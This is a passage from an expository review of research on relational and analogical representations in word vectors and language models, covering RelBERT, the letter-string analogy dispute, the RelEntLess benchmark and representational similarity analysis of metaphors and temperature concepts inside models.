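Liu and colleagues suggest instead that a good fourth word is hard to think of, so people under time pressure may settle for one that comes to mind easily, even if they would recognise a better answer. In that case the parallelogram could still describe what makes an analogy good. As evidence, they report that completions from six recent language models fit the parallelogram better than human completions do. They also fine-tuned GloVe's vectors (continued their training) so that analogies formed better parallelograms.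 The adjusted vectors gave higher ranks to the answers that people and language models had produced, and predicted human ratings of the analogies better.

This is a reasonable defence of the parallelogram as a theory of good analogies. But all these comparisons use GloVe's vectors, so they concern which words people and models choose. Liu and colleagues point out that it is still unknown whether the models' own representations have this structure.

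### Training a language model to output relation vectors

Difference vectors are harder to define inside a language model, because a word has no single fixed vector and information about how "hot" relates to "cold" may be stored at another position in the sentence. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) therefore introduced RelBERT, a language model trained to output a relation vector. The same team extended the method in 2023.

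RelBERT starts from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained to fill in blanks. RoBERTa uses the words on both sides of each position, unlike a model that generates text from left to right, so its hidden state at "hot" can contain information about "cold" later in the sentence. RelBERT inserts the word pair into a sentence that begins "Today, I finally discovered the relation between hot and cold" and continues "hot is the [blank] of cold". The pair's vector is the average of RoBERTa's final hidden states for every token except the blank.

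The training data come from SemEval-2012. For each of the 79 relations, the ten pairs with the highest typicality scores serve as positive examples and the ten with the lowest scores as negative ones. The researchers also treat the ten broad types as relations, and they set aside a fifth of the pairs for validation. Training then adjusts RoBERTa's parameters so that pairs with the same relation get similar vectors and other pairs get dissimilar ones. The main version of the 2023 model does this by minimising a loss called InfoNCE. For a pair with vector a, another pair p with the same relation, and a set of negative examples n, the loss is

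−log [ exp(cos(a, p)/τ) / ( exp(cos(a, p)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(a, n)/τ) ) ]

where the sum runs over the negative examples and τ is a constant, here 0.5. Suppose a is hot:cold, p is big:small, and there are only two negative examples, whose cosines with hot:cold are 0.2 and 0. If hot:cold and big:small have a cosine of 0.8, the loss is 0.41. If their cosine is only 0.4, the loss rises to 0.75. The loss falls when the positive pair moves closer to hot:cold or the negative ones move further away.

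An earlier alternative, the triplet loss, compares one positive example with one negative example at a time. It is zero once the negative example is further away than the positive one by a set margin:

max(0, |a − p| − |a − n| + margin)

Neither formula contains a target for degrees of similarity. All ten positive pairs of a relation count as equally good examples of it, although the online workers had scored them differently. RelBERT's cosines may still vary in a way that matches human judgement, but the training doesn't directly optimise for this, and a multiple-choice test would not show whether they do.

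To answer an analogy question, the researchers pick the candidate pair whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the given pair's vector. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the larger RelBERT model (354 million parameters) from Ushio and colleagues. The column for unmodified RoBERTa comes from a different method, which inserts each candidate into the sentence "A is to B what C is to D" and picks the one to which RoBERTa assigns the highest probability.

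| Question set | Chance | fastText differences | RoBERTa, unmodified | RelBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 20.0 | 47.1 | 40.6 | 73.3 |
| U2 (school exercises) | 23.6 | 38.2 | 50.4 | 67.5 |
| U4 (harder exercises) | 24.2 | 38.4 | 49.8 | 63.0 |
| BATS (word forms, facts and meanings) | 25.0 | 70.7 | 69.9 | 80.9 |
| Google (word forms and facts) | 25.0 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 95.2 |
| SCAN (metaphors and science) | 2.5 | 21.7 | 12.1 | 27.2 |
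| NELL (named entities) | 14.3 | 59.8 | 38.2 | 65.8 |
| T-REX (named entities) | 2.1 | 23.0 | 36.1 | 64.5 |
| ConceptNet (everyday concepts) | 5.9 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 47.5 |

RelBERT scored higher than fastText on all nine sets, though only slightly on Google's, where fastText left little room for improvement. On the SAT set, RelBERT scored far above LRA (56%) and GPT-3 (54% without examples), which has 175 billion parameters. GPT-4 scored 79.6% with one wording of the question and 62.5% with another.

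Small differences in score between RelBERT models mean little, because the same model's score varies from one training run to another. Ushio and colleagues trained the smaller version three times with different random starting points, and its SAT score ranged from 54.3% to 59.9%. Three runs of the larger version, with less data in each training step, scored between 68.2% and 71.9%.

### Existing knowledge or new training

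A fine-tuned model may score highly because RoBERTa already contained the relational information and fine-tuning only made it accessible, or because the model learned something new from the SemEval examples. The researchers argue that most of the knowledge was already there. Their main evidence is that RelBERT handles relations very different from those in its training data.

Although SemEval's relations concern the meanings of ordinary words, the larger RelBERT correctly answered 90.0% of the BATS questions about word forms, slightly more than fastText. When the researchers searched over a million word pairs for those closest to dog:dogs, they found cat:cats, horse:horses and other plurals. RelBERT also did well on questions about named entities, such as a sports team and its coach. The training data contain almost no named entities, although Ushio and colleagues say there are none; one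 of the 79 relations links a class to an individual and includes river:Nile. A few hundred pairs could not have taught the model facts such as who coached the Miami Dolphins.

The named-entity results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the model may not need to know facts about the entities. The wrong answers in NELL are pairs with other relations, plus the correct pair in reverse order. If only the correct answer lists a team and then a person, the model can pick it by recognising which name is a team and which is a person. Simple differences between fastText vectors reach 59.8% on these questions, six points below RelBERT. T-REX provides stronger evidence, because RelBERT scores 64.5% there and fastText 23.0%.

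The researchers also removed a whole type of relation from the training data and tested the model on it. For the 2021 version they left out class inclusion (flower:tulip), then measured how well the vectors distinguished it from other relations on five datasets. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* reports that the scores for class inclusion changed by −1.5 to +5.0 points, so the missing examples made little difference. In 2023 they repeated the test with five types of relation and the smaller model. Most changes were again small, but on one dataset the score for opposites fell from 68.2 to 60.5 when the training data contained no opposites.

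In these tests, the researchers trained a separate classifier on RelBERT's vectors, using labelled examples of every relation, including the one left out of RelBERT's training. The results therefore show that a classifier can learn the omitted relation from the vectors, but not that pairs with that relation have similar vectors. On some of the datasets, a classifier hardly needs relation vectors. On BLESS, for example, a classifier given the two words' GloVe vectors side by side scored 93.3, while the larger RelBERT scored 92.0.

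Another comparison kept the training data the same and changed the language model. The smaller RelBERT, built on RoBERTa, scored 59.9% on the SAT questions. The same procedure gave 44.7% with BERT and 40.4% with ALBERT. These differences suggest that some of the relevant knowledge came from the starting model, not just from the SemEval pairs. Even if RoBERTa is simply better at learning from examples, that advantage would also result from what it had learned before.

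The 2021 paper compared RelBERT with RoBERTa vectors taken in the same way but without changing the model's parameters, and found that fine-tuning was critical for good results. The wording of the sentence hardly mattered. Ushio and colleagues replaced "the relation" with unrelated phrases such as "pizza" and "Napoleon Bonaparte", then trained a new model with each. Average accuracy over the nine question sets was 59.0% with the original wording and at least 56.2% with the replacements. Evidently, RelBERT produces relation vectors because training has made the average of its hidden states represent relations, not because the sentence mentions one.

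The choice of training examples also affects what the vectors capture. When Ushio and colleagues trained the smaller model on named entities from NELL, it reached 82.5% on the NELL questions, 20 points more than with the SemEval pairs, but its SAT score fell to 36.1%, which is worse than subtracting fastText vectors. It would be odd for the vectors to depend so much on the training examples if fine-tuning merely uncovered relation vectors already present in RoBERTa.

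The most plausible reading is that RoBERTa supplied most of the knowledge about words, while fine-tuning mostly determined which word pairs have similar vectors. Before fine-tuning, the model already held information from which one could work out that a barista makes coffee and a baker makes bread, but averaging its final hidden states would not have given barista:coffee and baker:bread a high cosine similarity. A success for RelBERT is therefore evidence that the original model had relational knowledge in some form, but poor evidence about which relations it represented as similar, because fine-tuning was designed to change those similarities.

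The training also does not fully separate relations from the words that have them. Ushio and colleagues grouped RelBERT's vectors for pairs within a single relation, to see whether they captured finer distinctions than the relation's label. For "is found at", the larger model put child:school, prisoner:jail and fish:aquarium in one group, and computer:office, book:shelf and coat:closet in the other. The groups differ in whether the first word names a living thing. Ushio and colleagues conclude that the groups reflect the kinds of thing involved more than any difference in the relation, though one could argue that a prisoner is in a jail in a different sense from a coat in a closet.

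Later work has looked for relation vectors without changing the model's parameters. Cowley and colleagues use difference vectors. Other researchers have built a word pair's vector from the outputs of attention heads, and these vectors gave the high correlations with the Ichien tables.

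## How language models answer analogy questions

A simpler test is to give a language model an analogy question and see what it answers. This requires no access to the model's parameters, so researchers can use it on commercial models as well as open ones. They can let the model write an answer, or supply candidate answers and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them.

### Questions with four words

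Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared people with a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned with human feedback. For questions such as hot:cold::big:?, they filled in each candidate answer and took the most probable version as the model's answer. They left the question and the chosen answer in the prompt for the next question, because people taking a test also remember earlier questions.

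GPT-3 did at least as well as people on three of the four question sets, including the SAT questions, and slightly worse on the fourth. (The 54% quoted above, just under the students' 57%, is for an earlier version of GPT-3.) On the fourth set, both people and GPT-3 did worse on far analogies, in which the first two words have little in common with the last two, than on near ones. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were about three times as high on the near analogies, though with so few questions the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 8.5. Webb and colleagues count this as a similarity to human reasoning. One would also expect this pattern if the answers depended partly on how similar the words were.

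Their critics do not contest these scores. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) left out the four-word questions because language models solve such analogies easily, probably thanks to the word vectors they learn. This explanation is plausible for easy questions but less so for SAT questions, where subtracting fastText vectors answers only 47% correctly. The two groups disagree mostly about analogies between strings of letters.

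### Letter strings

Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter puzzles for studying analogy. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". These puzzles require almost no knowledge of the world, and researchers can generate as many new ones as they need.

Webb and colleagues used six rules, such as extending a sequence, removing a repeated letter or sorting letters into order. They made some puzzles harder by changing the second string so that the rule no longer applied directly. The solver has to treat each pair of letters as a unit for i i j j k k l l, and work backwards for l k j i. A few puzzles applied a rule from letters to words. For example, if a b c changes to a b d, then cold cool warm should change to cold cool hot.

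GPT-3 outperformed 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on the puzzles, with an odds ratio of 1.76. If the students had solved half the puzzles, for example, GPT-3 would have solved 64%. The types of puzzle that were hard for people also tended to be hard for GPT-3 (r = 0.70). GPT-3 did worse when the researchers removed the opening line "Let's try to complete the pattern" or wrote the puzzle as a sentence, but its scores stayed within the normal human range. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, meaning one that arose from predicting text, without training on analogy problems.

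### Altered alphabets

The ordinary alphabet appears very often in the training data, so a model might continue i j k with l or m just because it has seen that sequence many times. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) describes a general way to check for this, which is to change the conditions of a task so that the same procedure still works but the familiar answers do not. A model with a general procedure should do about as well as before, while one that relies on familiar conditions should do worse. Across a range of tasks, the models mostly did worse but stayed above chance, which suggests that they rely partly on general procedures and partly on familiar conditions.

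Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), applied this idea to letter strings and disputed the claim about GPT-3. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, then ran a more systematic test. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions and printed the new alphabet above each puzzle. For example, if b and u trade places, part of the alphabet becomes r s t b v w. A puzzle that requires replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet should then turn r s t b into r s t v, whereas the usual alphabet would give r s t c. They also made up alphabets of symbols. All the puzzles were of the easiest kind, without changes such as doubled letters.

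The table gives the accuracy over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one.

| Solver | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| People (136 recruited online) | 75.3 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 |

People did about equally well with every alphabet. The models' accuracy fell when the alphabet was reordered, and fell further when symbols replaced the letters. To check that the models could use the new alphabets at all, Lewis and Mitchell asked them for the letter that comes after a given one, and GPT-4 was right at least 99% of the time.

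People and the models also made different kinds of errors. These puzzles have no single correct answer, and someone who answers i j k e has followed a reasonable rule, "replace the last letter with e". About 39% of people's errors followed an alternative rule like this, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's.

The human advantage was clearest on the easiest puzzles. When Lewis and Mitchell added the harder kinds in their longer study, human accuracy across all alphabets dropped from 75% to 36% with one complication and 26% with three, while GPT-4 scored 27% and 20%. People also did much worse with symbols than with letters once a puzzle had a complication, so human reasoning isn't entirely robust to unfamiliar material either. Human scores also depended on who was tested, as Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better than the California students on easy puzzles with the ordinary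 alphabet, where GPT-3 had seemed to do better than people.

### Counting or analogy?

In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Webb, Holyoak and Lu accept that GPT-4 does poorly with altered alphabets but explain this differently. They argue that a model has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list to solve these puzzles, and language models are known to be bad at counting. A person who can't count might fail the same puzzles and still understand analogies.

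They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. Half of the puzzles used steps of one place in the altered alphabet, and half used steps of two. GPT-4 generally used its programs to look up the letters' positions without being told to. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, but without programs it did significantly worse than they did. The results were nearly the same with a new alphabet that could not have been in the training data.

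The test had only 120 puzzles, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of equality. Judging from the errors that Webb and colleagues list, GPT-4 solved 67% of the one-step puzzles and 50% of the two-step ones. It solved none of the 20 puzzles in which one letter was out of place, though 16 of its 20 answers followed an alternative rule that fitted the example.

The two versions of GPT-4 also differed in more than the ability to count. The researchers told the plain version to give only its answer, but the version with programs usually wrote out its reasoning at length first, and some of the improvement may have come from that written reasoning. However, GPT-4 got nine of the ten two-step "extend the sequence" puzzles wrong, and in those nine it had not used a program to measure the step, which favours the counting explanation.

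Difficulty with counting explains errors on the two-step puzzles better than errors on the one-step ones, which only require finding the next letter in a printed list. GPT-4 could do that almost perfectly when asked directly. Difficulty with counting also does not obviously explain a later result on digit matrices, a task that Webb and colleagues had invented so that no model could have seen it. A simple matrix has the rows 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 _, and the solver fills in the blank. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to either.

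A model trained to continue text may have particular difficulty with gaps in the middle, as it does with counting. But if every failure is explained this way, it becomes hard to say what would count against the claim that the model reasons by analogy. A failure also doesn't prove that there was no reasoning. Webb and colleagues are right that a task can demand several abilities at once, and Lewis and Mitchell are right that the models' success depended on features of the task that should not matter. These positions are compatible and differ mainly over whether "analogical reasoning" should mean dependable performance on analogy problems or an ability that can be separated from skills such as counting.

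The published version of the longer study has a narrower title, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*. The narrower claim is appropriate because every model in the dispute dates from 2022 to early 2024. The letter-string puzzles also do not test relations such as "opposite of", except for the few that use words.

### Completions from newer models

Liu and colleagues gave six newer models the 846 four-word problems that Peterson and colleagues had given to people. They ran four wordings of each problem ten times on each model, which produced 203,040 answers. For the problems built from SemEval pairs, 390 people then judged relational similarity directly, rating from 1 to 7 how similar the relation in C:D was to the relation in A:B. Eight to ten people rated each completed analogy.

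The researchers scored models and people on each problem by averaging the ratings of their answers, giving more weight to more frequent answers. GPT-5-mini scored 0.18 points higher than people, o4-mini 0.17, Qwen3-235B 0.15, DeepSeek-V3.1 0.13 and Gemma-3-27B 0.08. The smallest difference, 0.006 for Qwen3-32B, was not significant.

These differences are small on a seven-point scale. When only the most common answer to each problem was counted for each model and for people, no model had a significant advantage, and Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B scored slightly below people. The models scored higher on average because their answers varied less. The most common answer made up 85% of a model's responses to a problem on average, but only 64% of people's. Suppose that the models and people have the same most common answer, rated 6, and that all their other answers are rated 4. The models' average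 is then 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × 4 = 5.7 and people's is 0.64 × 6 + 0.36 × 4 = 5.3, so the models seem better at analogies even though their most common answer is the same.

Part of this difference comes from the set-up. Each model's answers come from one system, while the human answers come from many people, some of them presumably tired or confused. The researchers also ran the four open models with a setting that removes the least probable words at each step, which prevents some odd answers.

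Even so, the models sometimes found answers that people had missed. For enigma:puzzlement::explosion:?, models suggested "shock", which raters scored at 6.38, compared with 5.62 for the best human answer, "chaos". Liu and colleagues report that 58.9% of the models' distinct answers did not appear among participants' answers to the same problem, and take this as a sign that the models were not copying from their training data. The inference is doubtful, because the training data contain far more than one group's answers, and "explosion" and "shock" occur together fairly often in ordinary text.

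### Whether the geometry belongs to the models

The models' answers formed better parallelograms than people's in GloVe's space, but this can't show how the models reached their answers. Liu and colleagues therefore also looked for parallelograms inside the four open models. They took the hidden states for the words in an analogy from every fourth layer, with each word either on its own or inside the full sentence. They then measured how closely the difference vectors for A:B and C:D aligned, and how well this alignment predicted the human ratings. The standardised coefficient is the change in the rating, in standard deviations, when the alignment rises by one standard deviation. It was 0.193 for GloVe. For the models' hidden states, with each word on its own, it was 0.094 in Gemma-3-27B and between 0.033 and 0.041 in the other three. The coefficients were even lower for words inside the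 full sentence.

There is little evidence that these models answer well because their hidden states form parallelograms. The test does not rule out this explanation, since a strong effect in a few layers could disappear in results that combine all layers. It also detects only one kind of structure. For instance, a model could represent "opposite of" at the last token of the prompt even if the difference between its states for "hot" and "cold" does not match the difference between its states for "big" and "small".

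The parallelogram does not predict the ratings very well in GloVe's space either. The similarity between the predicted vector and the actual answer's vector had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings, or 0.24 with the fine-tuned vectors. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the ratings.

### Ranking pairs of names by degree

Accuracy on analogy questions does not show whether a model distinguishes degrees of a relation. *A RelEntLess Benchmark for Modelling Graded Relations between Named Entities* (Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert, 2024) tests this with named entities such as people, companies and countries. Microsoft is known for Windows and Apple is known for MacOS, but Apple is better known for the iPhone, so Apple:MacOS is a weaker example of "known for" than Microsoft:Windows. The benchmark measures what this report calls typicality.

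The dataset covers five relations: "competitor or rival of", "friend or ally of", "influenced by", "known for" and "similar to". Seven annotators scored every pair from 1 (clearly not an example) to 5 (clearly an example), and reconsidered their scores where they disagreed sharply. The correct ranking orders the pairs by their average score. A model receives a short description of the relation and five very good examples, such as Dell:HP for rivals, and ranks 84 to 105 other pairs. The model's score is Spearman's ρ between its ranking and the annotators' ranking, multiplied by 100.

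Ushio and colleagues usually scored pairs one at a time instead of having the model write out a ranking. They asked whether a pair was also an example of the relation, added the answer "Yes", and calculated the perplexity of that answer, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. If "Yes" is a single token with a probability of 0.8, its perplexity is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and at a probability of 0.5 it is 2. Pairs with lower perplexity rank higher. A second format puts the new pair at the end of a list of examples, without a question. For some models, the score in this format covered the whole text, including the names, so a pair of obscure names could rank low just because the model assigned the names a low probability.

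The table gives each system's average over the five relations, in its better format where the researchers tried both.

| System | ρ × 100 |
|---|---|
| One annotator against the average of the other six | 77 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 62 |
| Flan-UL2, 20 billion | 60 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 59 |
| GPT-3 | 59 |
| GPT-4 | 57 |
| RelBERT, larger version | 40 |
| Differences between fastText vectors | 17 |

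GPT-4 had to sort the whole list in a single answer, a harder task than the other models had, because OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities. The published abstract reports no apparent benefit from model size beyond the best models, Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters and OPT with 13 billion. Below those sizes, larger models did much better in both families. OPT's score rose from 33 with 125 million parameters to 59 with 13 billion, then fell to 58 with 30 billion. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current models, and the levelling-off at 13 billion parameters in one family doesn't show how size affects later ones.

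The 15-point gap to the human figure understates the gap to the best possible score, because a single annotator's scores are noisy. Flan-UL2 beat the human figure on rivals, 79 to 76. The annotators' scores had an average correlation of about 0.69 with one another. From this, the formula for reliability gives a ceiling of about 0.97 for a model that predicts the average of all seven annotators. That ceiling is probably too high, because the annotators had revised some scores after learning that they disagreed with the rest.

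The models sometimes mistakenly gave high ranks to pairs with a strong connection other than the one in the question. Flan-T5 ranked New York:York and cannoli:canneloni among the most similar pairs, apparently because the names look alike. OPT and GPT-3 ranked Coca-Cola:Pepsi high for "known for", and several models put Armenia:Azerbaijan near the top for "friend or ally of".

### Different routes to the same answer

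A model could arrive at the answer "small" to hot:cold::big:? in any of three ways. It may detect that hot and cold are opposites and then find the opposite of big. It may answer without using the first pair, since "small" is the word most strongly associated with "big". Or this analogy may have been in its training data, and the model may reproduce the rest of the text from memory.

For many of the analogy problems in Liu and colleagues' data, association with the third word, C, is enough to narrow down the answer considerably. Ranking all words by their GloVe similarity to C placed 89% of the models' answers in the top 0.1% of the vocabulary, compared with 86% for the parallelogram rule. This test is lenient, since 0.1% of the vocabulary is about 2,200 words, and the parallelogram rule did better at the very top of the list.

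Researchers can design questions that make some ways of reaching an answer less likely. If a model answers "small" to hot:cold::big:? but "huge" to hot:scalding::big:?, the first pair must have affected its answer. The SAT questions include wrong candidates that are strongly associated, which makes association a poor guide. New questions are harder to answer by recall, but their parts may still be familiar. A model that has never seen hot:cold::big:small as a whole has certainly seen "hot and cold" and "big and small", and a tendency to complete familiar phrases would be enough to produce "small".

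Each of these controls removes one explanation for success, but it may add a difficulty unrelated to relations, as the altered alphabets may have done by requiring counting. A model that answers wrongly may therefore lack the relation, or it may have the relation but fail to handle the format. For example, the conversational models in the RelEntLess tests sometimes left pairs out of their rankings.

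A model's explanation of its answer is limited evidence of how it found that answer. Webb and colleagues point out that GPT-4's correct answers came with accurate explanations of the rule. But an explanation written after the answer could be accurate even if the model had found the answer by association. When GPT-4 wrote and ran a program before answering, it could use the program's output, which probably shaped the answer.

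Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it uses the same internal state for hot:cold as for big:small, or separate states that both lead to correct answers. To find out, they have to compare the hidden states directly, or patch them from one analogy into another and see whether the answer changes.

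## Comparing patterns of similarity inside models

The simplest way to compare hidden states is to take the cosine between them, but this can miss structure that two groups of concepts share. A model could represent water words in one region of its space and temperatures in another, so that every cosine between the groups is near zero, and still arrange both groups in the same way. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can detect such a match because it compares the similarities within one group to those within the other, rather than comparing vectors across groups.

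### Second-order isomorphism

In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that the relations among mental representations should resemble the relations among the things they represent. They called this a second-order isomorphism. For example, the representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash.

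Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, turned the idea into a method for neuroscience. They wanted to test computational models against recorded brain activity. This normally requires knowing which unit of the model corresponds to which recorded cell or point in a brain scan. A table of similarities removes this requirement because its rows and columns stand for the stimuli. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe such a table as a summary of which distinctions a system emphasises and which it plays down.

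To carry out an RSA, a researcher chooses a set of items and records each system's vector for every item. The researcher then computes the distance between every two items within each system, giving one table per system, with 45 distances for ten items. Finally, the researcher lists the distances from both tables in the same order and correlates the lists, often with Spearman's ρ. Ichien and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they correlated BART's predictions with their tables of human judgements.

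The two systems can also be two layers, two models or two sets of concepts in one model, as long as each item in one has a counterpart in the other. Researchers have also used RSA to select attention heads and to study noun compounds.

### A rotated copy

Suppose a model represents three kinds of water and three temperatures with these vectors:

| Water | Vector | Temperature | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
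| icy | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 °C | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| warm | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 35 °C | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| boiling | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 100 °C | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Every water vector has a cosine of 0 with every temperature vector. The difference vectors for boiling minus icy, (−1, 1, 0, 0), and 100 °C minus 1 °C, (0, 0, −1, 1), also have a cosine of 0 with each other. The two domains therefore share no direction for "hot" or for "warmer".

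Within the water words, however, the cosines are 0.6 for icy and warm, 0 for icy and boiling, and 0.8 for warm and boiling. The temperatures have the same three cosines, so the correlation between the tables is 1. A single rotation, which swaps the first two entries of a vector with the last two, turns each water vector into the vector for its temperature. A model with this arrangement could use this one rotation to get from any kind of water to its temperature, instead of a separate link for each.

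In a permutation test of this match, there are six ways to pair the three kinds of water with the three temperatures. The correct pairing has a ρ of 1, and the others have 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1. The average is 0, but a random pairing has a one-in-six chance of being correct, so the lowest possible p-value with three items is about 0.17. With six items there are 720 pairings, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.0014.

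RSA may also fail to distinguish a correct match between two scales from a reversed one. If the three vectors in each domain were evenly spaced, pairing icy with 100 °C and boiling with 1 °C would give a perfect correlation, just as the correct pairing would.

### Water words and temperatures in a real model

Cowley and colleagues looked for a match of this kind in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with 26 layers. They made a vector for each concept from 72 prompts, each with two contrasting replies. For "snow", another language model wrote one reply that featured snow and one that did not mention water in any form. For 35 °C, one reply gave that reading on a thermometer and the other described the display as unclear. The researchers averaged Gemma's hidden states over all the tokens in the replies with the concept, subtracted the same average for the replies without it, and scaled the result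 to length 1. The result is called a steering vector because adding it to the hidden states should steer the model's output towards the concept.

The water texts contained no numerical temperatures and the temperature texts contained no water words, so no text linked the two domains explicitly.

The researchers placed 18 water words on three scales: phases (ice to steam), precipitation (hail to rain, with steam at the top) and descriptions (icy water to boiling water). They gave each word a typical temperature. For every two words on the same scale with different temperatures, they computed a difference vector, which they call a move, from the colder word to the warmer one. Each of the 49 moves has a numerical counterpart. For example, icy water to boiling water corresponds to 1 °C to 100 °C.

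Each table contains the cosine distances between all 1,176 pairs of these differences, so it records how similar the relations within one domain are to one another. If the step from icy to boiling water is more like the step from cold to hot than like the step from cool to warm, then the step from 1 to 100 °C should be more like the step from 8 to 55 °C than like the step from 15 to 35 °C. The study does not measure the relation between boiling water and 100 °C, or compare any of the similarities with human ratings.

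For the permutation test, the researchers shuffled which word went with which temperature 5,000 times and rebuilt the second table each time. At layer 10, they found:

| | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ with the real pairing | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average ρ after shuffling | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 95th percentile after shuffling | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| p-value | at most 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
| Average cosine between matching differences | 0.07 | 0.08 |

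The real pairing also scored above the 95th percentile at the other eight layers tested, in both units. The low cosines mean that the step from icy to boiling water points in a largely different direction from the step from 1 to 100 °C. Even within a domain, the average cosine between differences is only 0.16 for water and 0.24 for Celsius, so neither has a single dominant "warmer" direction.

Cowley and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into thousands of simpler features, to look for features that matching concepts have in common. Boiling water and 100 °C shared none of their 20 strongest features. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the link between the domains mainly in how each domain's concepts are arranged.

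### Why shuffled labels still correlate

The shuffled scores average 0.31 rather than zero because many of the differences share a concept. Suppose four unrelated concepts a, b, c and d have vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. Then b − a and c − a have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain −a. The cosine of b − a and c − b is −0.5, because b is added in one and subtracted in the other. The cosine of b − a and d − c is 0, because they have no concept in common.

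Any other four unrelated concepts would give the same table, so the correlation between the two tables would be 1 even though the two sets have no relation to each other. Shuffling the labels would not change this, because two differences that share a concept before the shuffle still share one after it. Every shuffled score would therefore also be 1, and the permutation test would correctly find no evidence of a match.

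The evidence for a link between water words and temperatures is therefore the gap between 0.62 and 0.31, which is about five standard deviations of the shuffled scores. The researchers also compared the 18 concept vectors directly instead of comparing their differences. The average shuffled score was then zero, as in the three-item example, and the real scores at layer 10 were 0.33 for Celsius and 0.48 for Fahrenheit. Both were significant, so the temperature result does not depend on using difference vectors.

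### Metaphors and professions

Cowley and colleagues then tested three metaphors that George Lakoff and Mark Johnson had described: "importance is size", "argument is war" and "ideas are food". They paired words such as "huge" with "important", "attack" with "criticise", and "digest" with "comprehend". The texts used each word literally, so "attack" always meant an armed assault.

They repeated the tests on two larger models. The table shows how many of the tested layers had a significant match.

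| Comparison | Gemma-2-2B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water and Celsius | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Water and Fahrenheit | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Importance is size | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Argument is war | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Ideas are food | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The food metaphor is the weakest case. At layer 10 in Gemma, the researchers removed one pair, swallow and accept, because at least one of its two vectors had failed to steer the model. Without that pair, the match was no longer significant.

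The war and food results also depend on using difference vectors. With the concept vectors themselves, "ideas are food" failed at every layer in all three models, and "argument is war" passed at only two layers, both in Qwen. Cowley and colleagues argue that taking differences cancels meaning that the concepts in a domain share, which makes the relevant structure easier to detect. That is plausible, but the evidence for two of the three metaphors still depends on one way of building the tables.

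"Importance is size" passed in both forms. However, size and importance are both nine-step scales, and the instructions for writing the texts named each word's neighbours on its own scale (tiny and medium-sized for "small"). Any two ordered scales might match to some extent. The permutation test can't rule this out, because shuffling the labels destroys the order. Comparing size with an unrelated scale, such as age, would help show whether the match is specific to importance. The same concern applies to the match between water words and temperatures, although that match suggests that the water words are arranged by warmth.

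The last test compared five professions, each with six roles. For example, the doctor, patient and clinic in medicine correspond to the lawyer, client and law firm in law. Only two of the ten pairs passed in Gemma: medicine with dentistry (ρ = 0.92) and law with teaching (ρ = 0.91). The other eight had correlations between 0.77 and 0.84, but the shuffled scores were nearly as high. If no professions really matched and the ten tests were independent, two or more pairs would pass about 9% of the time. In the larger models, two or three pairs passed.

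Cowley and colleagues suggest that the vectors for different professions are too similar for the method to work. At layer 10, vectors from different professions had an average cosine of 0.76, compared with 0.87 for vectors from the same profession and 0.39 to 0.59 for vectors from the two sides of a metaphor. Other similarities between professions may therefore hide the match between roles.

The directions of the differences give a more positive result. For all ten pairs of professions, the average cosine between matching differences was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled pairings, ranging from 0.25 to 0.55. The vector from doctor to patient thus points partly in the same direction as the vector from lawyer to client, as the parallelogram model predicts. The professions seem to share relational structure that RSA mostly failed to detect.

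Matching differences in the three metaphors also had cosines above chance at every layer in Gemma, though only 0.07 to 0.25. Their directions are mostly but not entirely unrelated, so the contrast between a shared arrangement and a shared direction is less sharp than the paper's conclusions suggest. The positive cosines for size and importance indicate that larger corresponds to more important, which the tables alone may not show.

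### Weak vectors and hand-chosen pairs

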